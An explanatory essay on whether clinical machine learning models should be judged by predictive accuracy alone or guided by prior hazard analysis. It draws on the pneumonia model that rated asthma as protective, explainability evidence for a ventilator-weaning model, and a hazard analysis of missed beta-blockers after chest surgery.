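# Black-box machine learning versus learning guided by a hazard analysis

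## Hazard analysis, learned models and the choice between them

Machine learning methods build a predictor from recorded examples instead of from rules that a person writes. A hospital might use one to turn ten years of patient records into a formula that estimates each new patient's risk of deteriorating overnight. Before anyone relies on that formula in a ward, or on a similar one in a car or an aircraft, someone has to decide what would make it trustworthy.

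In black-box machine learning, people use a model if it predicts well on records that weren't used to build it, and how it reaches its predictions matters little. In learning guided by a hazard analysis, engineers and clinicians first list what could go wrong and why. They use the list to decide which measurements to give the learning algorithm, which errors to penalize most, and what the algorithm should find. If the finished model conflicts with the list, either could be wrong, and someone has to investigate.

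Most projects fall between the two answers. But the answers lead to different practical decisions, such as whether to discard a measurement because nobody can explain why it should matter, and both have serious defenders.

### Hazards and guidewords

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm if nobody controls it, a definition close to the one in *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021). For example, it is a hazard for a hospital patient with diabetes to have fast-acting insulin in the blood and no food in the stomach. The causes might be a late supper trolley or a nurse who injected too soon. The effect is low blood sugar, which can end in a seizure or a coma. A control is anything that prevents a cause or makes an effect less severe, such as a rule that nurses inject only once the tray is on the table.

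People often confuse hazards with their causes. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, warn engineers against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is only a cause. The hazard is a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance, and an analyst who starts from the brakes will easily miss the other ways a car can get too close. Similarly, White (2019) argues in *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* that the concept of a hazard is not well understood in Britain's National Health Service, even though its standards for health software put hazards at the centre of risk management.

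A hazard analysis is a systematic search, made before or during design, for hazards, their causes, their effects and ways to control them. Many versions descend from HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), which came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) explains that HAZOP rests on the assumption that problems arise only when something deviates from what the designers intended. A team of experts therefore goes through the design piece by piece, using short prompts called guidewords to imagine how each piece might deviate.

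Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted the idea to computer systems under the name SHARD, which examines flows of information using five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect (Jia and colleagues' term for what Pumfrey called "value"). The same guidewords can be applied to an everyday task, such as a nurse injecting six units of fast-acting insulin just before a patient's supper at six o'clock.

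| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody gives the dose | The patient is away having a scan | Blood sugar climbs all evening | An alert for any dose still unsigned at half past six |
| Commission | The patient gets a second dose | The first nurse forgot to sign the chart | Blood sugar falls too low | Signing at the bedside |
| Early | The injection comes 45 minutes before the food | The nurse is getting ahead of a busy round | Blood sugar falls before supper | No injection until the tray arrives |
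| Late | The injection comes two hours after the food | The ward is short of staff | High blood sugar first, then a possible low in the night | A call to the doctor before any late dose |
| Incorrect | The patient gets 60 units | Someone reads a handwritten "6U" as 60 | Severe low blood sugar, perhaps coma | The word "units" in full, and a second nurse's check |

Filling in such a table takes some imagination, since one guideword can suggest several deviations. An omission might mean missing a single dose or every third dose. Pumfrey has analysts start at the output of a process and work backwards, so they can describe each earlier fault by the later deviation it leads to. They then look for plausible causes. If a deviation has none, they set it aside and record why.

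Pumfrey, who developed the method, reports a trial on an aircraft subsystem in which a team of specialists needed two days to analyse seven information flows, but confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described. In another trial, an engineer at British Aerospace Airbus identified a fault that the development team had found only during rig testing. The analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that followed, though Pumfrey cautions that this one discovery distorts the figures. He also writes that the deviations suggested by the guidewords "will almost certainly exclude some which are possible".

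STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts map who or what controls what, then consider how each control action could be unsafe. According to slides by Thomas (2020), an action can be unsafe because it is missing, is given when it should not be, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon. This analysis helps with accidents in which no part breaks, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software mistook a false signal from the landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres up.

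A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method from the University of York that helps developers write a safety case for a learned component. The method links the hazards of the whole system to safety requirements on that component.

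### The vocabulary of learned models

A variable, or feature, is a measured quantity that a learning method receives as input. The variables on the insulin ward might include the dose, the injection time and the patient's weight. The outcome, or label, is what the model should predict, such as whether blood sugar drops too low before morning.

A model is a black box if people use its outputs without knowing how the inputs produce them. This can happen because the model is too complex for anyone to follow or because the vendor keeps it secret. In an intelligible model, a reader can see directly how the predicted risk changes with each input, for instance as a curve of risk against dose.

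That curve is readable, but it may not show cause and effect. Nurses tend to give a bedtime snack to patients whose blood sugar is already falling. In the records, snacks may then be associated with more overnight lows, even though they prevent some of them. This is confounding, a misleading association caused by a third factor, here the falling blood sugar. It doesn't make the model's predictions worse as long as nurses keep giving snacks in the same way, but it becomes dangerous when someone reads the model as advice and stops the snacks.

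Such models are usually scored on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both are needed because a useless model can still have high accuracy. If 10 patients in 200 have a low in the night, a model that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, with 100% specificity but zero sensitivity.

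Both numbers depend on the risk threshold at which the model raises an alarm. The AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly picked patient who will have a low than to a randomly picked patient who will not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But a ward still has to choose a threshold, and a good AUC does not guarantee an acceptable number of missed cases at that threshold.

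### Analysis first, then learning

Jia and colleagues combined hazard analysis and machine learning in a study of heart medication after chest surgery, and in their discussion they give a general argument for doing so. The hazard analysis comes first because it identifies which variables are worth exploring and gives the researchers an idea of what kind of knowledge to expect. The alternative, in their words, is "just believing what the ML is telling us". The researchers then use what the machine learning method learned from real records to check whether the hazard analysis was sound. Without that check, the analysis may have little bearing on how a hospital works.

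The approach draws on safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's distinction between work as people imagine it and work as they do it. Jia and colleagues add work as observed through data, and treat none of the three as definitive. Suppose the insulin guideline calls for injection when the tray arrives, but the records show a third of injections half an hour earlier. The nurses may be injecting early, or they may be signing the chart at the start of the round and injecting later, in which case the practice is fine and the data are wrong. Only someone who knows the ward can tell, so the approach sends surprising results back to clinicians.

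Starting with a question also has a practical advantage. Process mining, a technique that reconstructs the usual order of events from computer logs, often produces what Jia and colleagues call a "spaghetti" model when analysts run it on all the data at once. Such a model shows so many connections between events that analysts can't learn anything useful from it.

The argument is partly circular. Jia and colleagues hope that learning can also reveal factors the analysts never considered, but a method that receives only the variables on the analysts' list cannot find a cause that is missing from it. Pumfrey's own caution implies that some causes will usually be missing. The method can still show that a listed cause makes no visible difference, or that two listed causes are related in an unexpected way. A test of whether the list is complete has to include variables that are not on it.

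### Prediction as the test

The best-known argument for the other side is twenty years older. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician, had returned from thirteen years of consulting and was dismayed by university research. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures. He placed 98% of statisticians in the first, who assume that a fairly simple equation produced the data and then estimate the numbers in it. Those in the second treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well.

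Breiman objected that the first culture's conclusions describe the equation and not nature. If the equation matches nature poorly, the conclusions may be wrong, and the usual checks often fail to reveal the mismatch. In his simulation with seven variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. He called insisting on an assumed model from the start a "straight jacket" and preferred to judge a model by its predictions on cases held back from training.

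Breiman's best medical example concerns 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard tool in medical journals, reduced this to 17.4% and ranked variables 7 and 11 as the most important. A random forest, in which many randomly varied decision trees vote on each case, reached 12.3% and ranked variables 12 and 17 highest. Using either of those two alone gave an error of 14.3%. The forest was harder to interpret, but it predicted better and also seems to have given a better idea of which measurements mattered. The gap between the two methods is only about eight patients, which is weak evidence for a general rule, but Breiman found that forests beat single trees on all ten other data sets he tried. He advised researchers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand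 why".

Breiman also found that many different models can predict about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for an equation, and many of the resulting equations typically come within 1% of the lowest error, even though they imply that different variables matter. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Predictive success therefore does not identify a single explanation. Breiman responded by averaging over many models, but a safety engineer could conclude instead that knowledge of causes might help to choose between equally accurate models when the data cannot separate them.

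Breiman used such knowledge himself. For the US Environmental Protection Agency he built a model to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, the patterns of fragments that appear when a machine breaks the molecules up. He studied the known hallmarks of chlorine, turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and got a decision tree that was 95% accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. A project on smog in Los Angeles, with more than 450 weather variables, failed because of false alarms, which he blamed partly on the primitive methods of the time. He objected to assuming an equation. A hazard analysis assumes none, so much of his criticism does not apply to it, but his objection to discarding variables does. He argued that random forests work better with more variables, and an expert who removes every variable without an obvious purpose may be removing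 information.

The strongest reply appeared alongside Breiman's essay. The statistician David Cox accepted that a black box can be the better choice when the future closely resembles the data, as in short-term flood forecasting. But he wrote that much prediction is different. For example, someone may want to know how cancer rates would change if doctors used a tenth fewer X-rays, and past records address that only indirectly. The statistician Brad Efron observed that the post office only needs something that reads handwritten addresses correctly, while the physician who first studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease.

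A hospital model is usually closer to Cox's X-rays than to the post office. Staff act on its predictions by changing treatments that helped shape the records. Good results on held-back records are still necessary, but they count for less when using the model changes the conditions it was tested under.

### How safety researchers use learned models

In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) suspected that researchers were putting learned components into dangerous systems faster than anyone was checking them. They surveyed papers rather than people, and found 140 relevant ones from 2015 to 2020 in selected journals and conferences on safety, software engineering and machine learning.

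The largest group, 74 papers, used machine learning as an outside tool for analysing safety, for example to study the role of human factors in accidents at sea. Another 38 used it in designing safety-critical systems, and 36 dealt with the safety of systems that contain learned components (a few papers fell into two groups). The first group's share was larger in the safety journals and conferences, where the counts were 51, 14 and 15. On this evidence, safety researchers have mostly used learned models to find out about hazards, as Jia and colleagues do, and have much less often treated them as a possible source of hazards, and none of the papers did both.

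The suspected rush showed up only in places. Overall, the numbers of papers on design and safety checking were nearly equal, partly because safety papers increased in 2020. Askarpour and colleagues say their suspicion would have been correct before that year. Transport looked worse, as a separate search of two conferences on vehicles and traffic found no papers on the safety of learned components in six years at one and only a couple at the other. The main search relied on words in titles, so it probably missed relevant work, and publication counts are at best a rough guide to what engineers do inside companies.

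### Five points where prior analysis can enter

Developers can use prior analysis in any or all of five parts of building a model: the inputs, the outcome, the training objective, the expected relations and the tests.

The insulin table requires the time of the meal as well as the time of the injection, because an injection is "early" or "late" only relative to a meal. A hospital database may hold only the injection time. Someone working from the table would notice the gap, but someone who started from the database might never think of it. The outcome data can have gaps too. If nurses measure blood sugar at night only in patients they are worried about, a model trained on recorded lows partly learns which patients nurses check. Qi and colleagues apply guidewords directly to this stage of the work, including data collection and labelling. In their analysis of an underwater robot, human labelling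 mistakes are one cause of poor predictions.

The training objective is the quantity that training tries to maximise or minimise. By default, it may treat a missed low and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed low can end in a coma and a false alarm leads to an unneeded finger-prick. A hazard analysis gives a reason to weight them differently. It also lets the team write down expected relations before training, such as that risk should rise with the delay between injection and food. If the model shows the opposite, the team has found a data error, a confounder or a mistake in its own beliefs. This check works only if someone can read the relation out of the model, so it favours intelligible models, or at least tools for probing opaque ones.

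Finally, each row of the table can become a test. A model with a good AUC across the whole ward may still fail on the evenings that matter, when supper was late. AMLAS formalises this step by deriving requirements for the learned component from the system's hazards. This is not easy to do well. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) note in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not suit machine learning.

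Some errors in the prior analysis are harder to correct than others. A mistaken expectation about a relation takes an afternoon to investigate, provided the team is willing to believe the data. A missing test leaves a weakness undiscovered, but someone can add the test later. An omitted variable is harder to correct, because training cannot recover a measurement that the method never received. Breiman's preference for more variables is therefore most persuasive here, and an expert's list of variables needs more outside checking than the rest of the analysis.

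## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which would save money and spare the low-risk patients the dangers of a hospital stay. The researchers hoped to test the best model in a clinical trial.

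The most accurate models were neural networks, whose layers of calculations people can't easily interpret. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team decided the neural networks were too risky to use on real patients. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and reanalysed another of the project's data sets with a newer method.

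### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk

The warning came from a less accurate model that learned if-then rules for the same problem. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. This was surprising because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked its doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real, because people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. When they arrive, staff treat them as high-risk patients and may send them straight to intensive care. All this seems to work so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

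This is confounding, as with the bedtime snacks on the insulin ward, except that here good care made a dangerous condition look protective. The doctors' explanation is plausible but was an informed guess. The 46 variables in the reanalysed data set cover each patient's history, examination, blood tests and chest X-ray. None records how quickly the patient reached care or what treatment followed, so the team could not have checked the explanation with them alone.

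A model that has learned this pattern can be accurate on past patients and still do harm when doctors follow it. If it rates a patient with asthma as low risk and the doctor sends the patient home, the patient loses the treatment that made the risk low. Testing the model on held-out records does not reveal this problem, because those patients also received the treatment.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern but couldn't inspect them to confirm it. They could have addressed this problem in several ways, such as retraining without the asthma patients or removing the asthma variable. The researchers worried more that the networks might contain similar errors that no rule had exposed. For example, if doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending pregnant women home.

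Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but it gives each variable a single readable weight, so a researcher could change the weight for asthma from negative to zero or a positive number. The team went ahead only with intelligible models and accepted some loss of accuracy.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

In its basic form, logistic regression allows only straight-line relations between a variable and the risk. That is a problem for something like body temperature, which is dangerous when it is either too low or too high. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Caruana and colleagues used a version known as GA2M, which adds terms for some pairs of variables:

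g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts this probability to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because contributions from different variables can be added on that scale. The constant β₀ sets the baseline risk. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much each value of the variable xⱼ raises or lowers the log odds. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables, and a reader can view it as a heat map.

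The baseline risk of death was about 10%, or −2.2 in log odds. The model adds about 0.35 for an age of 86 and adds 1 for a fever above 41.5°C. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, which means a 30% risk of death. If the patient also has asthma and the asthma term subtracts 0.5 (an invented figure), the risk falls to 21%. A doctor who distrusts this can set the asthma term to zero, which brings the risk back to 30%, or to +0.5, which raises it to 41%.

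The algorithm first fitted a curve for each variable, using many small decision trees. It then used the remaining errors to rank all 1,035 possible pairs of variables and kept the ten most useful, so the finished model had 56 terms. Repeating the training on 100 random resamples of the patients gave each curve a rough error bar.

The data set contained 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tried a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The AUCs were as follows:

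| Method | Death from pneumonia (46 variables) | Return within 30 days (3,956 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single variables only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

GA2M was the most accurate model on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 AUC on the same pneumonia data, so GA2M came close to matching them. GA2M's advantage over logistic regression came partly from relying less on experts. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided each continuous variable into ranges, such as ten age bands. When Caruana and colleagues trained GA2M on these ranges instead of the raw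 numbers, its AUC dropped by about 0.01, most of that advantage.

GA2M learned the asthma pattern and also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. In a later account, Caruana adds heart disease. He suspects the same cause, since these patients are already under medical care and probably get faster and more aggressive treatment. The 1990s team missed the other patterns because the rule-learning program never produced rules about them. Caruana believes the neural networks had learned them anyway.

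The curves also exposed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. For 91% of patients the database contained a zero, meaning that staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal. The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, though they can't rule out that the second is an artefact of the model.

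Caruana regards the asthma pattern as an error only for some uses of the model. An insurer predicting how many patients will die under their usual care should keep the pattern, because it makes the forecast more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to send home should remove it, because that decision changes the care patients receive, and relying on the pattern could be dangerous.

### What a hazard analysis might have caught

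In Caruana's account the asthma rule came as a surprise, so apparently nobody had listed this danger in advance. People with ordinary expectations about medicine noticed it after training, and they were lucky to, because they noticed it in a different model from the one they hoped to use. We can reason about whether an earlier hazard analysis would have caught it, but we have no evidence.

An analyst using STPA would start from the decision that the model supports. Sending a patient home is a control action, and it is unsafe if the patient needs hospital treatment. One possible cause is a predicted risk that is too low, so the analyst would have to ask what the outcome variable measures. The decision depended on how likely patients were to die if doctors sent them home, but the records showed who died after whatever care they received. Any group that doctors treat with special urgency will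 therefore look safer than it is. The analyst could reach this conclusion without thinking of asthma, and it applies equally to heart disease and pregnancy. The analyst would also have noticed that the data contained nothing about treatment.

The analysis could also have produced a list of conditions that ought to raise the risk. A team can check such a list even on a black box, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in real records and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. The altered records may be slightly unrealistic, but a consistent fall would be easy to notice. An intelligible model is therefore convenient but not essential for checking dangers that someone has already named. It is more valuable for finding dangers that nobody has named, such as heart rates recorded as zero, which a clinical team would probably not have listed.

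But the hazard analysis might also have made things worse, because a team that knew the asthma data were misleading might have removed the variable before training. Caruana advises in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* to keep every suspect variable, let the model become as biased as it can, and then edit what it has learned. This makes sense because other variables, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, partly identify the same patients. Without the asthma variable, the model could still underestimate their risk through these variables, and the error would be harder to see.

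Editing has a similar weakness. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the wheezing term may still carry part of the effect. The doctor also can't learn the correct value from the data, because they don't show what happens to asthma patients who go without the extra care. Testing on the held-back records can't confirm that an edit was right, because those records contain the original pattern and the edited model will probably score slightly worse on them.

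### Whether accuracy is enough

The asthma rule is a standard example in a dispute about whether hospitals should use black boxes. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks they almost never need to. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that intelligible models are necessarily less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful variables, as in most patient records.

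She also argues that interpreting a model can make the next version more accurate. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But when the team interpreted the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin's experience conflicts with Breiman's advice to find an accurate model first and understand it later.

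Many developers instead keep the black box and add a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that such explanations "must be wrong", because if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even when the two agree, the explanation may give the wrong reason for the prediction. For example, a model that predicts rearrest might use only age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model that uses race could match the first model's predictions fairly well, which would wrongly suggest that the first model also uses race.

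Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate intelligible model exists. A milder version would require developers to report how accurate an intelligible model can be on the same task. She admits that intelligible models take more computation and expert time, and that interpretability is much harder to define in image recognition, where deep neural networks have a large advantage.

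The 2015 results on pneumonia and readmission support Rudin on accuracy, and Caruana makes the same claim for data in tables. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, are more cautious. They accept that simpler models sometimes perform worse and think developers should judge case by case whether the loss is worthwhile. They also say simple models can do well with carefully prepared variables, and they recommend using one whenever possible. Even when every term in a model is readable, an error like the asthma rule could go unnoticed if there are too many terms to read. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues examined only the six most important ones for each of three patients.

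The opposing view, which Cinà and colleagues set out before replying to it, is that careful testing matters more than understanding. Its supporters argue that medicine already relies on drugs that work for unknown reasons, and that clinical trials are better evidence that something works than a plausible explanation is. They add that a less accurate model can lead to deaths, so insisting on one because it is easier to understand needs a strong justification. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice".

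Defenders of black-box models can interpret the pneumonia case differently. The neural network had learned to predict who dies under existing care, and may have learned this very well. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who can safely go home, which is a different question. If hospitals used models only for the exact decisions they had been tested on, this network would never have been used for triage, and nobody would have had to look inside it. People can also easily mistake the curves in a readable model for causal effects, as Caruana and colleagues warn.

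This is a good argument for testing models where doctors will use them, but to test the pneumonia network properly, a hospital would have to send some patients home on its advice. Someone must first judge whether this is safe, and they would need information like the asthma rule to do so. Cinà and colleagues similarly argue that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins.

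Less demanding tests would probably not have revealed the asthma problem. Even external validation, which usually means testing a model on data from somewhere else, might have missed it. Doctors at another hospital would probably also treat asthma patients quickly, so the network would have looked accurate there too. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation.

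Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticise explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. According to Cinà and colleagues, they argue that explanations can help people assess a model in general, but not decide whether to trust it about one patient. Users often can't tell whether an individual explanation makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi's research also suggests that people find explained systems more trustworthy even when they are less accurate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. Experiments with physicians can test for this directly.

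Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem is worst with images. If a program highlights the part of a scan that shows a kidney, nobody knows whether it has recognised the kidney or something irrelevant in the same place. But with a patient record, an explanation might point to the glucose level, which a doctor can check and think about. In 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still listed instability, poor fidelity to the model and too little clinical testing among the weaknesses of explanations added afterwards.

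### Explanations as safety evidence

Some safety researchers take a middle position and use explanations as one kind of evidence among several. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, tried this with a model that predicts when an intensive care patient is ready to come off a mechanical ventilator. Staff who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was therefore that the prediction be timely.

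Jia and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Boston, and gave the model 25 variables. They chose a convolutional neural network, a type best known for image recognition, because it had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a single decision tree. This gap is far larger than any in the 2015 comparison by Caruana and colleagues, and about as large as the neural networks' lead over logistic regression on one of the 1990s pneumonia data sets. It counts against the idea that intelligible models are just as accurate. But complexity alone did not improve accuracy, since an ordinary neural network (0.784) and a random forest (0.748) both did worse than logistic regression. Jia and colleagues did not test an additive model, so it is unclear how much accuracy they would have lost by using the best intelligible model. They say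 developers should prefer an intelligible model if it performs about as well.

They used explanations in three ways, beginning with the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours of its removal, and the medical literature suggested that staff might have removed it too early. The researchers suspected that training on these patients would lead the model to recommend removing the tube too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient for whom the two gave different predictions. The network trained with them wrongly classified this patient as ready to have the tube removed.

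To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each training patient had affected that one prediction. The method, known as influence functions, calculates

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training patient, t is the test patient and L is the model's error on a patient. The gradient ∇L shows how that error changes with the model's internal numbers, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the total training error. If I is positive, giving patient z slightly more weight in training would make the prediction for patient t worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients were ones who had needed the tube again, and among the influential patients from this group, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore left the group out.

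Here the suspicion came from medical knowledge before the explanation method tested it. But one test patient is little evidence, especially one chosen because the networks' predictions differed. The excluded patients are also the clearest examples of the harm that the safety requirement should prevent, so labelling them as not ready might have been better than excluding them.

The second kind of explanation ranked the variables by importance. A method called DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for a real patient with its activity for a reference input, here the lowest value of every variable, and divides the difference among the variables. On average across all patients, the most important variable was how sedated or agitated the patient was, followed by the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Age, gender and ethnicity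 hardly mattered. The ranking agreed with clinicians' expectations and with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

A ranking of features by importance is reassuring when doctors agree with it, but it might not have revealed the asthma error. Doctors consider asthma important in pneumonia, so they would have been happy to see it near the top. The error was in the direction of asthma's effect, which the curves of an additive model show but an importance ranking does not.

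Finally, Jia and colleagues looked for the changes that would reverse a prediction. They took a 78-year-old woman with a model score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means continuing ventilation. A program generated three altered versions of her record that lowered the score to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Each version needed at least five changes, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model is robust for this patient, because no single variable could reverse the prediction. They add that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust in general.

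All three versions change the ventilator mode, halve one of the pressure settings, and have the patient pass a spontaneous breathing trial, a test of whether she can breathe without help. These three changes might be enough by themselves. Clinicians also do or arrange these things when they already think a patient is nearly ready, so the model may be learning partly from their judgement. If so, it would be less useful to them as a source of new information.

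Jia and colleagues fit this evidence into part of a safety case. Its main claim, that the model meets the requirement for timely predictions, rests on smaller claims about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training and the testing. The explanations support some of these claims, but others, including those about data quality, still lack evidence. Jia and colleagues accept Rudin's point that added explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model, and they rely on clinicians to judge whether the explanations make sense. They do not consider the evidence sufficient for using the model on patients, which would often also require clinical trials.

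## Beta-blockers after chest surgery

In the pneumonia and ventilator studies, researchers used medical knowledge to look for flaws in a model. Jia and colleagues had earlier done the reverse, using a learned model to look for flaws in a hazard analysis. They intended the model to check experts' beliefs about why patients miss a drug against a hospital's records, not to advise on a patient's care.

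Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Operations that open the chest often cause an abnormal heart rhythm, typically atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting properly. This can lead to a fatal stroke. Doctors disagree about whether everyone should get a beta-blocker after chest surgery, but patients who took one beforehand should at least continue.

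Giving a beta-blocker is hard after an oesophagectomy, the removal of the food pipe, usually because of cancer. The patient can't take anything by mouth, especially in the first week. If the surgeon has fitted a feeding tube, some medicines can go through it. Otherwise the drug has to go into a vein, and bisoprolol, a common beta-blocker, has no intravenous form. The doctor must then switch to a less familiar drug such as metoprolol, which the ward may not have in stock, and work out an equivalent dose. Some patients also get painkillers through an epidural, a fine tube in the back. Epidurals can lower blood pressure too, so combining one with a beta-blocker can be dangerous.

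### Five hazards, and the causes of one

Jia and colleagues began with work-as-imagined and later compared it with work-as-observed, the version of care that appears in hospital records. They merged several published guidelines into one pathway and drew a flowchart of the decisions. The surgeon decides on a feeding tube, the doctor prescribes, the pharmacist dispenses and the nurse gives the drug. They then applied SHARD, starting from the nurse and working backwards. Medical experts confirmed five hazards:

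| Guideword | Hazard | One of the listed causes | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A patient who took a beta-blocker before surgery gets none afterwards | The nurse withholds it because blood pressure is low | Atrial fibrillation |
| Commission | A patient gets a beta-blocker without needing one | A nurse on a busy ward gives it to the wrong patient | A bad interaction with other drugs or illnesses |
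| Incorrect | A patient gets the wrong beta-blocker | Someone makes a wrong substitution | A bad interaction with other drugs or illnesses |
| Incorrect | The dose is too small | A short-staffed ward misses some doses | Atrial fibrillation |
| Incorrect | The dose is too large | The doctor prescribes two forms so that the nurse can choose, and the patient gets both | Low blood pressure |

The guidewords "early" and "late" produced no separate hazards, because the researchers expected any harmful timing error to show up as too much or too little of the drug.

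They analysed only the omission further, because it was the most serious of the five, and listed five causes. The nurse may withhold the drug because the patient's blood pressure is low, perhaps from an epidural. The doctor or pharmacist may have supplied a form that can't be given by the available route. Perhaps nobody prescribed or dispensed the drug. An understaffed ward may miss doses, and an infusion pump may fail completely.

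Unlike the other causes, low blood pressure may make withholding the drug the right decision, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the omissions in the records are therefore good care, and a count of missed doses can't distinguish them from mistakes.

### Six variables from the records

The researchers used MIMIC-III to examine work-as-observed. Based on the hazard analysis, they looked for the type of surgery, the drug before and after it, the possible causes and the effect. They found six usable variables for 7,202 hospital encounters.

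| Variable | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Surgery | Procedure codes that were definitely, possibly or not for chest surgery |
| Beta-blocker before surgery | Any dose in hospital before the operation |
| Beta-blocker after surgery | Any dose within 24 hours after the operation |
| Low blood pressure | A first reading below 100 mmHg after 6 a.m. the next day |
| Epidural | Whether staff had placed an epidural tube |
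| Atrial fibrillation | A diagnosis code beginning with 427 |

The researchers chose the 6 a.m. reading because patients normally get their beta-blocker around then, so it is the reading most likely to influence the nurse. They included all kinds of chest surgery because oesophagectomy alone would have provided too little data. They also published their database queries, which not everyone who uses MIMIC-III does.

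The database doesn't cover staffing or pump failures, so the researchers dropped both causes. The six variables also leave out the wrong form of the drug and the missing prescription. Being unable to test understaffing is a serious loss, because the researchers had judged that it might be the most likely cause of a missed beta-blocker. Their list of causes at least made the gap obvious, and they planned to get the missing data from a hospital trust in Bradford, England.

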